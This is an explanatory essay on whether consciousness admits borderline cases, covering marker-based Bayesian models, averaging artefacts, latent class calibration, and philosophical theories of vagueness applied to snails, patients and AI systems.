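# Does consciousness come with a sharp edge? Vague facts and noisy observation

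## What it means for consciousness to look gradual

Borderline consciousness is a supposed condition in which a creature neither determinately has experiences nor determinately lacks them. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether it ever occurs. Those who believe it does compare "conscious" with words like "bald" and "green", which clearly apply to some things, clearly don't apply to others, and have cases in between where neither answer is right. Their opponents hold that a creature at a given moment either has some experience or has none, and that cases seem borderline only because it is hard to find out which. The dispute bears on how scientists interpret perception experiments, how doctors think about patients with brain injuries, and what people owe to animals, and perhaps machines, whose minds are hard to judge.

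Much of the discussion concerns a few ordinary cases, such as a patient waking from a general anaesthetic. A little earlier she presumably had no experiences, and now she is awake but muddled. Schwitzgebel (2021), in *On the Apparent Inconceivability of Borderline Cases of Consciousness*, asks whether the change must have been sharp, or whether for a while she was only "kind of" conscious.

The garden snail is another case. Its central nervous system has about 60,000 neurons, compared with 302 in a much-studied roundworm and 250,000 in an ant. Its eyes register light and dark but not shapes. Snails and their relatives can learn to avoid a food that came with something noxious, sometimes after one trial. A snail also stops eating when it is full and spends hours on courtship. Schwitzgebel (2020) reviews this evidence in *Is There Something It’s Like to Be a Garden Snail?* and concludes that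 "yes", "no" and "neither" all remain plausible answers to the title question.

In the last case, a volunteer in a hearing test listens through headphones to quieter and quieter sounds, and reaches a point where they cannot tell whether they heard a sound. Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies*, takes this case from earlier work by the philosopher Michael Tye.

### What "conscious" means

The dispute is about phenomenal consciousness, which a creature or state has when there is something it is like to be that creature or to be in that state. The phrase "something it is like" comes from Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay on what it is like to be a bat. It is a thin definition, and Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, relies on examples instead. The pain of pinching the back of your hand, the visual sensations of looking around the room, and your thoughts about whom you would bring back from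 the dead have an obvious property in common, and that property is phenomenal consciousness. Your knowledge that Obama was president in 2010 lacked it before you thought about it just now, and so do the small adjustments that keep you upright when you walk. The release of growth hormone and the regulation of the heartbeat lack it too, although the brain is involved in both. Schwitzgebel defines consciousness by example because a definition in terms of what it does, or what it consists of, would settle in advance the questions that theories ought to answer.

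People also use "conscious" to mean awake, responsive or aware of oneself. None of these is the same as having experience. A dreamer is asleep and may notice nothing in the bedroom, but there can still be some way it feels to be in that state, as Lee points out in *The Light & the Room*. From here on, "consciousness" means only phenomenal consciousness.

Scientists disagree about what in the brain makes a state conscious. According to global workspace theory, a state is conscious when its information becomes available to many systems in the brain at once, such as memory, reasoning and speech. Recurrent processing theory ties conscious perception to signals that later stages of sensory processing send back to earlier ones. According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the creature has another mental state that represents it. Integrated information theory equates consciousness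 with the information a system carries as a whole beyond what its parts carry separately, so on this theory even very simple systems can have a little consciousness.

The word also applies to both creatures and mental states. For the snail, the question is whether the creature ever has any experience. Nobody doubts that the volunteer is conscious, so the question is whether one mental state is conscious, the auditory system's response to one faint tone. The patient is plainly capable of experience, but it is unclear whether she has any conscious state at a given moment.

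Schwitzgebel connects the two uses. A system is determinately conscious if it sometimes enters determinately conscious states, and borderline conscious if it sometimes enters borderline states but never determinately conscious ones. A person could therefore pass through a borderline state every night without being a borderline conscious creature, whereas a borderline conscious snail would only ever be in a borderline state or have no experience at all.

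### Four situations that look gradual

Someone who calls consciousness gradual may be referring to uncertainty, faint experience, borderline cases or averages. All four can apply to the same patient on the same morning, which is one reason people confuse them.

Consciousness can look gradual because we are uncertain who has it. Lee notes that people sometimes call a coma patient "borderline conscious" when they only mean that nobody can tell whether the patient is conscious. There may still be a fact of the matter, even if nobody could ever discover it. A ranking of creatures can express the same kind of doubt. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, built a statistical model that combines evidence from 206 observable indicators, mostly rated by experts, under 13 perspectives on consciousness. The evidence very strongly favoured consciousness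 in humans and strongly favoured it in chickens. It weighed against consciousness in the large language models of 2024, though not decisively, and much more heavily against it in ELIZA, a simple early chatbot. This ranking reflects strength of evidence rather than degrees of consciousness, since the model treats consciousness as something a system either has or lacks and estimates the probability that the system has it.

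Even here, doubt and amount can get mixed. For each indicator, the experts gave their credence (their confidence from 0 to 1) that a system has it. But some indicators come in degrees, and Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that an expert's number for those may partly reflect how much of the indicator the expert expects to find. A reader who sees only the number 0.6 cannot tell whether it expresses doubt or amount.

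An experience can also be faint or simple and still definitely exist. In *The Negative Semantic Argument*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers gives the examples of a shape barely visible in the mist at twilight and the mumble of voices that a patient hears while sliding under an anaesthetic. There is definitely something it is like to see that shape or hear those voices. Tye (2023), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Panpsychism*, describes a scale of richness that runs from the view of a furnished room, with more shades and textures than anyone could put into words, to the bare experience of darkness. The degree of an experience, in this sense, is how intense, rich or extensive it is, given that it determinately exists.

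Philosophers disagree about whether having more intense or richer experience makes a creature "more conscious". Tye finds the idea incoherent, because a person can be conscious of more things but not more conscious. Lee and Mankowitz (2026), in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, reply that the comparison makes sense, because "conscious" sometimes works as what linguists call a minimal-standard adjective. "Wet" is such an adjective, since a little water is enough to make a towel wet, but one towel can still be wetter than another. In *Degrees of Consciousness* (2023), Lee argues that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, and that most theories imply it does.

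Whichever side wins that argument, there could still be borderline cases of consciousness, or none. Lee's example is mass. Some things have more mass than others, but whether a thing has mass at all is never a matter of degree. It also seems possible for a property to have borderline cases without coming in degrees. A car is no more a vehicle than a bicycle is, but a piece of cardboard that a child uses as a sled is a borderline vehicle.

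In a borderline case, it is neither determinately true nor determinately false that a word or property applies. A word or property is vague if it can have borderline cases and sharp if it cannot. "Bald" is vague because a man can have too little hair to be clearly not bald and too much to be clearly bald, whereas "exactly equal to four" is sharp. If consciousness is vague, there could be a moment in the patient's recovery when it was not quite right to say either that she was having confused experiences or that she was not. This would be stranger than grogginess, since a groggy person is having muddled experiences and so is determinately conscious.

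Averages can look gradual even when nothing in them is faint or borderline. Suppose a hundred patients each regain consciousness in an instant, but at different times over ten minutes. The share who are conscious climbs slowly from zero to one hundred per cent, though no patient is ever partly conscious. The same can happen within one person over time. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's 2021 post described retinal surgery under local anaesthetic and remembered hearing the surgeon and the anaesthesiologist talk, with gaps and without following what they said. The commenter counted this as a borderline case because a little patchy experience is like a few hairs on a bald head. Schwitzgebel disagreed, arguing that if there was determinately some experience, even a little, the patient was determinately conscious while it lasted. Simon, who denies that a creature can be a borderline case of consciousness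 at a single time, accepts that it can be indeterminate whether someone was conscious for most of an afternoon.

### A dim light is still on

A common comparison distinguishes faint experience from borderline experience. Simon suggests that asking whether someone is conscious is like asking whether a light is on. It may be bright or dim, but if it gives off any light at all, it is on. As a review of Tye's book on vagueness in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews puts it, "a dim light is still a definite light". On this view, the groggy patient is definitely conscious, though only faintly. The same would be true of a snail with nothing but a faint sense of touch, provided that it feels anything.

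The lamp comparison distinguishes these two situations well, but it is much weaker as an argument that borderline consciousness cannot exist. It supports the conditional claim that if there determinately is an experience, however slight, then the creature is determinately conscious. Both sides accept this, but they disagree about whether there is always a determinate answer to whether an experience is present. Using the lamp to rule out borderline cases assumes that there is, because it pictures consciousness as a quantity with a clean zero and counts everything above zero as "on". Lee agrees that the picture inclines people towards an on-or-off view, and even welcomes this, because it shifts their attention from mere uncertainty to the question at issue. But Lee does not think the picture rules out indeterminacy. Before modern biology, some people felt equally sure that everything is either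 alive or not, and it is now easy to think of a virus as a borderline case.

Real lamps lack the sharp boundary between on and off that the comparison needs. Simon concedes in a footnote that some people will find indeterminacy in light at the quantum level, but the problem also arises with an ordinary incandescent bulb. When someone cuts the current, the filament cools and fades, but any warm object in principle gives off some trace of visible light, so there is no last moment of glowing. Someone has to pick a threshold below which the bulb counts as out. A defender of sharp consciousness can answer that experience, unlike a filament, has a true zero. That may be right, but it needs a separate argument about experience, which the lamp comparison doesn't provide.

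Lee also distinguishes the light, which stands for whatever makes a creature feel some way at all, from the room it illuminates, which stands for the particular way the creature feels. Much of what seems blurry about experience belongs to the room. A person can picture a speckled hen without picturing a definite number of speckles, or see a line of print at the edge of vision without seeing which words are there. These experiences have vague content, meaning that the experience is determinately present but what it represents is imprecise. Lee compares this to an impressionist painting, which may show a garden very imprecisely although nothing about the brushstrokes themselves is imprecise.

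Tye gives two similar examples. A dentist starts drilling before the anaesthetic has taken full effect, and the patient cannot say whether the feeling in the tooth is pain or only pressure. A hospital patient turns up a morphine drip, and pain gradually gives way to pleasure, with a feeling in between that is hard to classify. In both cases the person clearly feels something, even though it is unclear what.

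Tye treats the hearing test in the same way, arguing that a volunteer who does not hear the tone still hears silence, so experience continues throughout. He supports this with a 2023 experiment by Goh and colleagues. Listeners judged one long sound to be longer than two short sounds that together lasted just as long, and they made the same mistake when the sounds were replaced with silences set in noise. This suggests that people perceive silence rather than merely fail to hear sound. If so, the fading tone is a poor example of a borderline conscious creature. It probably was anyway, because the volunteer can also feel the headphones. The tone may still provide an example of a borderline conscious state, because hearing silence does not establish whether the brain's weak response to the tone was itself conscious.

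### Two readings of the same appearance

With these distinctions in place the two sides can state their positions exactly. On the epistemic reading, for every creature and every moment, it is either true or false that the creature has some experience at that moment, and consciousness looks gradual only because observers are uncertain which. On the structural reading, consciousness looks gradual because the facts themselves include borderline cases. Someone who knew everything there is to know about the snail might still have no "yes" or "no" to report. (Some philosophers think that even "bald" has a sharp boundary which nobody can know. For their benefit Schwitzgebel rephrases the question: is "conscious" more like "green", or more like being in the lowest orbital of a hydrogen atom?)

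Supporters of either reading can accept that some experiences are faint or patchy, and that group averages combine patients who recover at different speeds. The structural reading also leaves room for uncertainty. A zoologist might have a credence of 0.4 that snails are conscious, 0.3 that they are not, and 0.3 that they are borderline. A second zoologist might be certain that snails are borderline, and a third might think that they are equally likely to be conscious or not, and that they cannot be borderline. All three would hesitate if asked for a plain answer, so their hesitation alone would not show which of them was right.

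For this reason, we can't tell which reading is right from the fact that consciousness looks gradual. Simon considers the usual descriptions, such as falling asleep slowly, the half-sleep that Italians call *dormiveglia*, and sounds that grow ever quieter, and finds each consistent with a determinate cut-off whose position nobody knows. An abrupt appearance doesn't settle the question either. Schwitzgebel accepts that the brain often switches quickly between states, but points out that even water does not freeze in an instant. A change that takes only a few milliseconds may still pass through in-between states.

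Suppose a chart shows a patient's responses returning smoothly over five minutes. The curve would look the same in each of three cases. She may have become conscious all at once in the second minute, before she could answer anyone. She may have had dim experiences from the start, which slowly grew richer. Or there may have been half a minute when the question of whether she was conscious has no answer.

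## How a yes-or-no fact can produce gradual evidence

The patient's chart can climb smoothly for five minutes even if she became conscious all at once. The chart records her responses, which are only signs of experience and can come late or not at all. A small statistical model shows how much apparent gradualness such signs can produce, and which observations would be hard to explain if consciousness were always a matter of yes or no.

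### A hidden variable and its markers

The model starts with a hidden variable that is 1 if a system is conscious and 0 if it is not. Observers cannot see this variable directly, so they rely on markers, which are observable features that they take as evidence of consciousness, such as a report, a behaviour or a brain signal. Some conscious systems lack a given marker, as when a paralysed person cannot speak, and some nonconscious systems have it, as when a recording plays a cry of pain. A marker's sensitivity is the share of conscious systems that have it, and its false-positive rate is the share of nonconscious systems that have it.

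Bayes' rule turns these numbers into a credence. The observer starts with prior odds that the system is conscious and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the system is conscious divided by its probability if the system is not. Suppose 80% of conscious systems and 30% of nonconscious systems have a certain marker. Finding the marker multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. Finding it absent multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

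Suppose an observer with a starting credence of 0.5 (odds of 1 to 1) checks a system for three such markers. Suppose also that the markers are conditionally independent, meaning that among conscious systems, having one marker doesn't change a system's chance of having another, and the same is true among nonconscious systems. If two markers are present and one is absent, the odds become about 2 to 1, a credence of 67%. The table shows what to expect among 1,000 conscious and 1,000 nonconscious systems.

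| Markers present | Conscious systems | Nonconscious systems | Credence that such a system is conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 343 | 2% |
| 1 | 96 | 441 | 18% |
| 2 | 384 | 189 | 67% |
| 3 | 512 | 27 | 95% |

The credences are graded even though each system is either conscious or not. Of the 573 systems with two markers, 384 (67%) are conscious and 189 are not. More than half of the 2,000 systems have one or two markers, so most would look intermediate to an observer with only three markers to go on. The credence also depends on the observer's initial credence. Someone who started at one in six would arrive at 29% rather than 67% after finding the same two markers.

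The Digital Consciousness Model works in a similar way with many more markers. Shiller and colleagues started with a credence of one in six for every system and got median results of 0.6% for ELIZA, 8% for the language models of 2024, 49% for chickens and 85% for humans. They warn against taking these percentages at face value, because they chose the starting point partly to make the differences easy to see. The human figure is below 100% because the model uses only the listed indicators and leaves out what people know from their own experience.

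In a footnote, Shiller and colleagues suggest that someone who thinks consciousness is vague could read the output as a degree of determinacy instead of a probability. On that reading, 49% would mean that chickens are about halfway between determinately conscious and determinately not conscious. But this number changes when the observer starts from a different credence or checks another marker, and neither affects whether chickens are a borderline case. This reading would therefore need a further argument connecting the observer's number to the chickens' actual state.

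Disagreement between theories also produces intermediate probabilities. If one theory implies that a system is certainly conscious and another that it certainly is not, someone who finds them equally plausible arrives at 50%. In the chicken analysis, the median result ranged from 0.2 to 0.82 depending on which single perspective was used. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, built another model with yes-or-no hidden variables, one for each of five levels at which theories locate what matters for consciousness. Their illustrative figures for current language models ran from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how they weighted the levels and interpreted the evidence. They present this range to show how sensitive the results are to assumptions, not as an established range for the probability.

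### Smooth curves from sudden changes

Averaging over trials can make a sudden change look gradual, just as uncertainty about a single case can. Suppose a brain signal jumps from low to high on every trial, but at a random moment within one second. Halfway through the second, the signal has jumped in about half the trials, so the average is about halfway between low and high. The average rises smoothly over the second, even though the signal doesn't rise gradually in any single trial.

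Neuroscientists have long debated whether ramps like these, recorded from monkeys making perceptual decisions, conceal sudden steps. Even individual trials can be hard to classify. In *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, researchers tried to sort single-trial signals into ramps and steps, and each description fitted about half the trials best. They concluded from other evidence that slow ramps were the better description. Averaging over neurons can mislead in the same way. According to *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making*, a population's activity can ramp up even when its individual neurons step.

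In the earlier example, averaging over individuals turned a hundred instant awakenings into a slow climb. Researchers who study learning have known about this problem for decades. *Slow or sudden* describes how a shift from studying individual animals to averaging over groups encouraged the view that learning is slow and gradual, even though many animals go from novice to expert quickly. The psychologist Krechevsky objected to group averages as early as the 1930s. Estes later pointed out that infinitely many different individual curves could produce the same average curve. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* applies this warning to people and animals who discover a rule suddenly but at different times. *Revisiting Hebb* raises the same doubt about memory experiments in which recall of a repeated list seems to improve gradually.

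One remedy is to line up the individual records at each subject's own moment of change before averaging them. If the changes are sudden, the average should then show a sharp step. But noise can create steps too. If a researcher defines the moment of change as the first run of good scores, some of the jump will come from selecting a point where scores happen to be high.

Smooth curves can also come from averaging a state that switches on and off. Imagine a patient who is alternately conscious for two seconds and unconscious for three, while a monitor reports one-minute averages. The reading stays steady at 40% of the way up the scale. If the conscious spells gradually lengthen, the reading rises smoothly, although at every moment the patient is either conscious or not.

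Auditory streaming is a real example. When high and low tones alternate, listeners may hear one stream of sound or two, and their perception can switch between them. Averaged over many trials, their reports of hearing two streams build up smoothly. *Buildup and bistability in auditory streaming as an evidence accumulation process* notes that a simple process alternating between two states, with realistic durations for each, reproduces this curve well. A smooth build-up in the average is therefore compatible with switching on individual trials, although the listeners are conscious throughout, so the example concerns what they hear rather than whether they hear anything.

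A yes-or-no condition that comes and goes can also look partial if it is tested infrequently. Delirium, an acute confusion common in intensive care, fluctuates in this way, and there is no perfect test for it. In *Delirium diagnosis without a gold standard*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2022) compared two clinical assessments of 73 patients, made on average nearly two hours apart, and found that they conflicted for 30. A patient who was delirious at ten o'clock and clear-headed by noon could fail one assessment and pass the other, and so look half delirious. The same could happen if one assessment was wrong. Two questionnaires that a relative filled in at the same time agreed for 51 patients, compared with 43 for the clinical assessments. That might be because the patient's condition had no time to change, or because the relative made the same mistake twice.

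### What the spread of the data can reveal

In all these examples, switching and a real intermediate state can produce the same average, but the spread of the data may distinguish them. Suppose a brain measure averages 0 in people who are not conscious and 10 in people who are, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. During recovery from an anaesthetic, the average across patients is 5. Half the patients may be conscious and half not, or all of them may be in the same intermediate state.

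Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is very different in the two cases. In a mixture of two groups it is

s² + p(1 − p)d²

where s is the standard deviation within each group, p is the share of people in one group, and d is the difference between the group means. The first part is the ordinary scatter of people around their own group's mean. The second part arises because the two group means lie away from the overall mean. Here each lies 5 points away, which adds 25 to the within-group variance of 4 and gives 29. If all the patients are in one intermediate state with the same scatter, the variance is only 4.

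The two accounts also predict different changes in variance over time. If patients switch one by one, the variance rises from 4 to 29 as the conscious share approaches a half, and then falls back to 4. If they all pass through the intermediate levels together, it stays at 4. But if patients recover gradually at different times, their underlying levels might at some moment be spread evenly from 0 to 10, giving a variance of about 12. So a variance above 4 does not establish switching, and researchers need to check whether the scores form two clusters or fill the range between them. They also need to know the scatter within a single state, which they can estimate from patients who are clearly awake or deeply anaesthetised. Some perception experiments use this contrast between a mixture and a single intermediate state.

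Even if the measurements fell into two perfect clusters, consciousness itself might not have a sharp boundary. For example, a patient's eyes might always be either clearly open or clearly closed, even if her return to consciousness included a borderline period.

Suppose an observer checks 20 independent markers, each present in 80% of conscious systems and 30% of nonconscious ones, as before. Conscious systems will have 16 markers on average and nonconscious ones 6. If the observer starts at even odds, finding 16 markers raises the odds of consciousness to about 44,000 to 1. The observer would end up with a credence between 5% and 95% for fewer than 4 systems in 100. So if consciousness is a yes-or-no fact and the markers are independent, intermediate credences should become rare as evidence accumulates.

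Suppose, though, that a system has 11 of the 20 markers. Bayes' rule gives a credence of 38% that it is conscious, but 11 is an unlikely count on either hypothesis. A conscious system has exactly 11 markers only 0.7% of the time, and a nonconscious system only 1.2% of the time. The most likely counts, 16 for a conscious system and 6 for a nonconscious one, have probabilities of about 22% and 19%. The credence doesn't show that both hypotheses fit badly, because Bayes' rule compares only the hypotheses the observer has included. A third kind of system with a 55% chance of having each marker, halfway between the other two rates, would have exactly 11 markers about 18% of the time.

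### Why a poor fit does not prove borderline consciousness

A system can have 11 markers without being a borderline case, for several reasons. One is that the markers are not independent. Shiller and colleagues call the assumption of independence in their own model "unrealistic" and recall Wittgenstein's story of a man who doubts a newspaper report and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Similarly, a system that uses language well may report its feelings, describe itself and follow instructions. These markers all depend on one ability, so counting them as separate evidence overstates what the observer has learned.

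Medical tests show how such dependence arises. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis in children. Children carrying more bacteria are more likely to test positive on all three microbiological tests, so the results are correlated even among children with the disease.

Modest dependence between markers is enough to make a count of 11 unremarkable for a conscious system. If the markers are independent, the count among conscious systems has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so 11 is nearly three standard deviations below the average of 16. If every pair of markers had a correlation of 0.2 among conscious systems, the standard deviation would be about 3.9, and 11 would be only 1.3 standard deviations below average.

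The system might also belong to a third group, whose members are all determinately conscious or all determinately not, but have different markers from the systems the observer used to set the rates. A marker's value as evidence depends on the population. Bayne, Seth and colleagues, in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, give the example of following commands, which may be strong evidence of consciousness in a human patient but not in some AI systems. Chandaria and colleagues discuss a completely locked-in patient, who is awake and conscious but too paralysed to show it through any behaviour. They argue that a marker that cannot apply to a system should leave the odds unchanged rather than count as absent.

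In the example, suppose 6 of the 20 markers require speech, and the system is an animal that cannot speak. If it is conscious, it should have 80% of the other 14, which is about 11. The animal looks like a borderline case only if the observer counts the 6 speech markers as absent, which gives the puzzling 38% probability of consciousness. An observer who leaves out those markers finds 11 present and 3 absent, and the odds of consciousness are more than 1,100 to 1.

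The markers of consciousness may also be graded even if consciousness itself is yes-or-no. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical model of this kind for medical tests. Every person either has the disease or doesn't, but also has some amount γ of a continuous trait. The chance that the person tests positive is Φ(a + bγ), where Φ is a standard curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a and b depend on the test and on whether the person has the disease. For consciousness, γ might be how rich or intense an experience is. A creature with very simple experiences could then have 11 markers while a creature with rich ones has 16, even though both are determinately conscious.

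These explanations are hard to tell apart with data alone. *Detecting Conditional Dependence Using Flexible Bayesian Latent Class Analysis* warns that a model that ignores dependence between markers may fit better with an extra group that does not exist. Psychologists can use a family of methods called taxometrics to test whether a set of symptoms reflects two groups or one continuum. According to *Clarifying Boundaries of Binge Eating Disorder and Psychiatric Comorbidity*, these methods require markers that separate the supposed groups well, usually by at least 1.25 standard deviations, and that correlate much less within each group than in the whole sample. Other models allow for both groups and continuous variation. But *Exploring Sensory Subgroups in Typical Development and Autism Spectrum Development* reports an argument that the question of how many groups a dataset contains may have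 no good answer unless the groups are well separated. Hard cases of consciousness are hard partly because the available markers do not separate them well.

The structural reading implies that there are borderline systems, but not how often they report, learn or avoid injury. The prediction of 11 markers also depends on an added assumption, the 55% rate. A borderline snail might have only 4 markers and so look like an ordinary nonconscious system. A good fit to the two-group model therefore would not rule out borderline consciousness, nor does a poor fit establish it.

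### Calibration without an independent standard

So far we have taken the rates of 80% and 30% as given. For a medical test, researchers can often find such rates by checking its results against a gold standard, such as a biopsy. Consciousness has no such standard. As Bayne and colleagues observe, nobody has an independent way to tell which members of a population are conscious, and anyone who had one would not need the tests. Shiller and colleagues could not count conscious and nonconscious systems, so they took their rates from the literature and from consultations with experts.

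Some philosophers conclude that nobody can calibrate methods of detecting consciousness. Michel's *Calibration in Consciousness Science* describes one such argument, by the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine. Calibrating a method requires another valid way of detecting the same thing, but many researchers hold that introspection is the only valid way of detecting conscious perception, which would leave nothing to check it against.

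Michel replies that this applies only to calibration that compares the results of different methods. Researchers can also study how a single method works and what distorts its results, much as an engineer can look for faults in a thermometer without a second one. Sceptics answer that introspection is too complicated to model this way. Michel's reply is most convincing for the experiments he discusses, in which adults press buttons to say whether they saw something. It helps much less with snails, which cannot make introspective reports.

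Bayne and colleagues recommend calibrating several tests against one another. If different tests are unlikely to share the same errors, their agreement is evidence that they detect the same thing. Researchers would begin with healthy adults, whose reports most people accept, and extend the tests step by step to patients, infants, animals and eventually machines, revising them along the way. This approach follows the history of the thermometer, which began with people's sense of hot and cold and eventually corrected it. In *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, Brown, Paul and Birch describe the method as a search for clusters among tests that are somewhat plausible at the outset, and ask where the search should start.

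Latent class models formalize this idea by inferring hidden groups from the pattern of agreement among several imperfect tests. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) applies the simplest version to three tests. This version assumes that there are two hidden groups and that test results are independent of one another within each group.

In the three-marker example, suppose an observer knows which markers each of the 2,000 systems has, but not which systems are conscious or what the rates are. Each marker turns up in 55% of the systems. If two markers were unrelated across the whole population, 30.25% of systems would have both, but 36.5% do. Since the markers are independent within each group, the extra 6.25 percentage points must come from mixing the two groups. This excess equals p(1 − p)d², the same expression as for the extra variance earlier,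 where d is now the difference between a marker's rates in the two groups.

This is not enough to determine both p and d, because a large difference between groups of unequal size can produce the same excess as a smaller difference between equal groups. To determine both, the observer also uses the third marker, subtracting each marker's average from its value and multiplying the three results. The product averages p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)d³ across the population, which is zero in this example. Since d is not zero, p must be one half, which makes d equal to 0.5. The average of 55% then gives rates of 80% and 30%. The observer has recovered all the numbers without knowing whether any particular system is conscious.

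The method also works when markers have different rates. Three yes-or-no markers produce eight possible patterns, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns, namely the size of one group and two rates for each marker. All seven numbers are therefore needed to estimate the model, and none are left to test it. In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) use more than three measurements to check the independence assumption for data labelled by AI systems. They also relax the assumption by allowing measurements to share errors that known features of each item explain. Applying this to consciousness would require knowing in advance which features cause markers to go wrong together.

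Violations of the assumption matter and are hard to diagnose. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four medical tests, two of which were related among people with the disease, and fitted a model that wrongly treated all four as independent. Standard checks detected a poor overall fit in 65% to 74% of cases, but they identified the related pair only 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly flagged an independent pair about 50% to 65% of the time. The model tended to overestimate the sensitivity of the related tests and underestimate how many people had the disease. Similar errors in a study of consciousness would make some markers look more sensitive than they are and undercount conscious systems.

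Real data can be troublesome too. In the delirium study, Moss and colleagues used a latent class model to estimate that the nurses' checklist caught 79% of delirious patients and never raised false alarms, and that the research assistants' assessment caught 88%. These estimates are hard to reconcile with the counts in the same paper. The checklist flagged 12 patients. If it never raised false alarms, all 12 were delirious, and the research assistants' assessment should have flagged about ten of them, but it flagged only three.

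Latent class models are still useful when the alternative is to treat one imperfect test as perfect. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* reports that this mistake does more harm than wrongly assuming independence. But the simplest latent class models are of limited use for testing whether consciousness is sharp. They assume that there are exactly two groups, so finding two is no evidence against a third, borderline group.

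The models also cannot identify what the groups represent. Swapping the labels "conscious" and "nonconscious", together with their rates, leaves the fit unchanged, so researchers have to assume that markers are more common in conscious systems. A good fit also doesn't show that the hidden difference is consciousness. Suppose the markers are open eyes, quick replies and steady posture, recorded in sleeping and waking people. A latent class model might separate two groups and estimate every rate correctly, but the groups would be people who are awake and people who are asleep, so anyone who was dreaming would be wrongly classed as nonconscious.

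## What "no sharp line" could mean

A statistical model with two hidden groups cannot represent a snail that is a borderline case of consciousness. Adding a third group for borderline cases would not help much, because its edges would be as sharp as those of the other two. People who say there is no sharp line between conscious creatures and the rest usually mean that there are no sharp edges at all. This is hard to say without contradiction, and philosophers disagree about how to do it. They developed most of their theories for words like "heap" and "bald".

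### A row of animals

Imagine a very long row of animals with a sponge at one end and a human at the other. Each animal differs from the next by a single cell or a single connection between cells, and somewhere along the row is a garden snail. Most people assume that the sponge has no experiences. It also seems that one extra connection could never make the difference between having experiences and having none. These two assumptions lead to trouble:

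1. The sponge is not conscious.
2. If any animal in the row is not conscious, the next one is not conscious either.
3. Therefore, the human is not conscious.

This is a version of the sorites paradox, named after *soros*, the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* entry traces it to the 4th-century BC philosopher Eubulides. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to create one, so by this reasoning a million grains do not make a heap. The argument also works in reverse. If the human is conscious, and losing one connection never removes consciousness, then the sponge is conscious too.

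The second premise is the obvious one to reject. The logician George Boolos observed that such premises have plainly absurd consequences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry explains. Here, repeated use of the premise yields "if the sponge is not conscious, the human is not conscious", which is false. But if the sponge is not conscious and the human is, then by ordinary logic a nonconscious animal must stand next to a conscious one somewhere in the row, and a single connection makes the difference between them. Anyone who denies that there is such a sharp line therefore seems to have to reject both the premise and its denial.

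### Conscious and determinately conscious

The word "determinately" offers a way out. With D for "determinately", B for "it is borderline whether" and p for any statement, the definition of a borderline case becomes

Bp = not Dp, and not D(not p)

"Not determinately conscious" describes both the borderline snail and the sponge, but "determinately not conscious" describes only the sponge.

Consciousness is sharp only if everything is either determinately conscious or determinately not conscious. This is stronger than the claim that everything is either conscious or not, which is commonly used to argue that consciousness must be sharp. The weaker claim follows from a law of classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, that for any statement p, either p or not p. By the same law, every man is either bald or not bald, and nobody infers from this that baldness has no borderline cases.

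To get from the weaker claim to the stronger one, we would need to assume that whatever is the case is determinately the case. Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, discusses a version of this assumption called "Dummett's Principle" and finds considerable reason to doubt it. Using it here would amount to assuming that there are no borderline cases. So a person can consistently accept that the snail is either conscious or not while thinking that it is a borderline case.

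### Four theories of a borderline snail

The theories differ over what "determinately" adds. The table shows how each treats three sentences about a borderline snail.

| Theory | "The snail is conscious" | "The snail is either conscious or not" | "The row has a first conscious animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | True or false, but nobody can know which | True | True, and one particular animal is the first |
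| Supervaluationism | Neither true nor false | True | True, but not true of any particular animal |
| Degree theories | Partly true, say to degree 0.5 | True to degree 0.5 | True to degree 0.5 or so |
| Vagueness in the world | Unsettled by the world itself | True, if the theory keeps classical logic | True on the same condition, but the world does not settle which animal |

Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. They therefore reject the second premise of the paradox and accept that there is a first conscious animal, though we can never identify it. On this view, to call a snail borderline conscious is to say that we cannot know whether it is conscious. Timothy Williamson, the theory's best-known defender, describes borderline cases as "unavoidable ignorance for a special sort of reason".

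Wright (1994) says in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* that epistemicists must show that these hidden boundaries exist and explain why nobody can find them. Williamson's argument that they exist starts from the idea that a sentence is true exactly when things are as it says. Suppose "the snail is conscious" is neither true nor false. Since it is not true, the snail is not conscious, so "the snail is not conscious" is true, which contradicts the supposition. Wright replies that someone who thinks a sentence can be neither true nor false can accept a weaker link between a sentence and its truth. If either "the snail is conscious" or "it is true that the snail is conscious" is true, so is the other, but when the first is neither true nor false, the second is false.

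Williamson argues that nobody can find the boundaries because knowledge needs a margin for error. Suppose you can judge how full a glass is to within five percentage points. You believe it is at least 60% full, and it is 61% full. You are right, but you would have believed the same if it had been 59% full, so you are right by luck and don't know that it is at least 60% full.

Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, points out that this explanation does not carry over directly to heaps. Someone who has counted exactly 100 grains is not guessing how many there are. And if 100 grains can make a heap, they can do so in every possible situation, so the belief that they can would not be false in any nearby situation.

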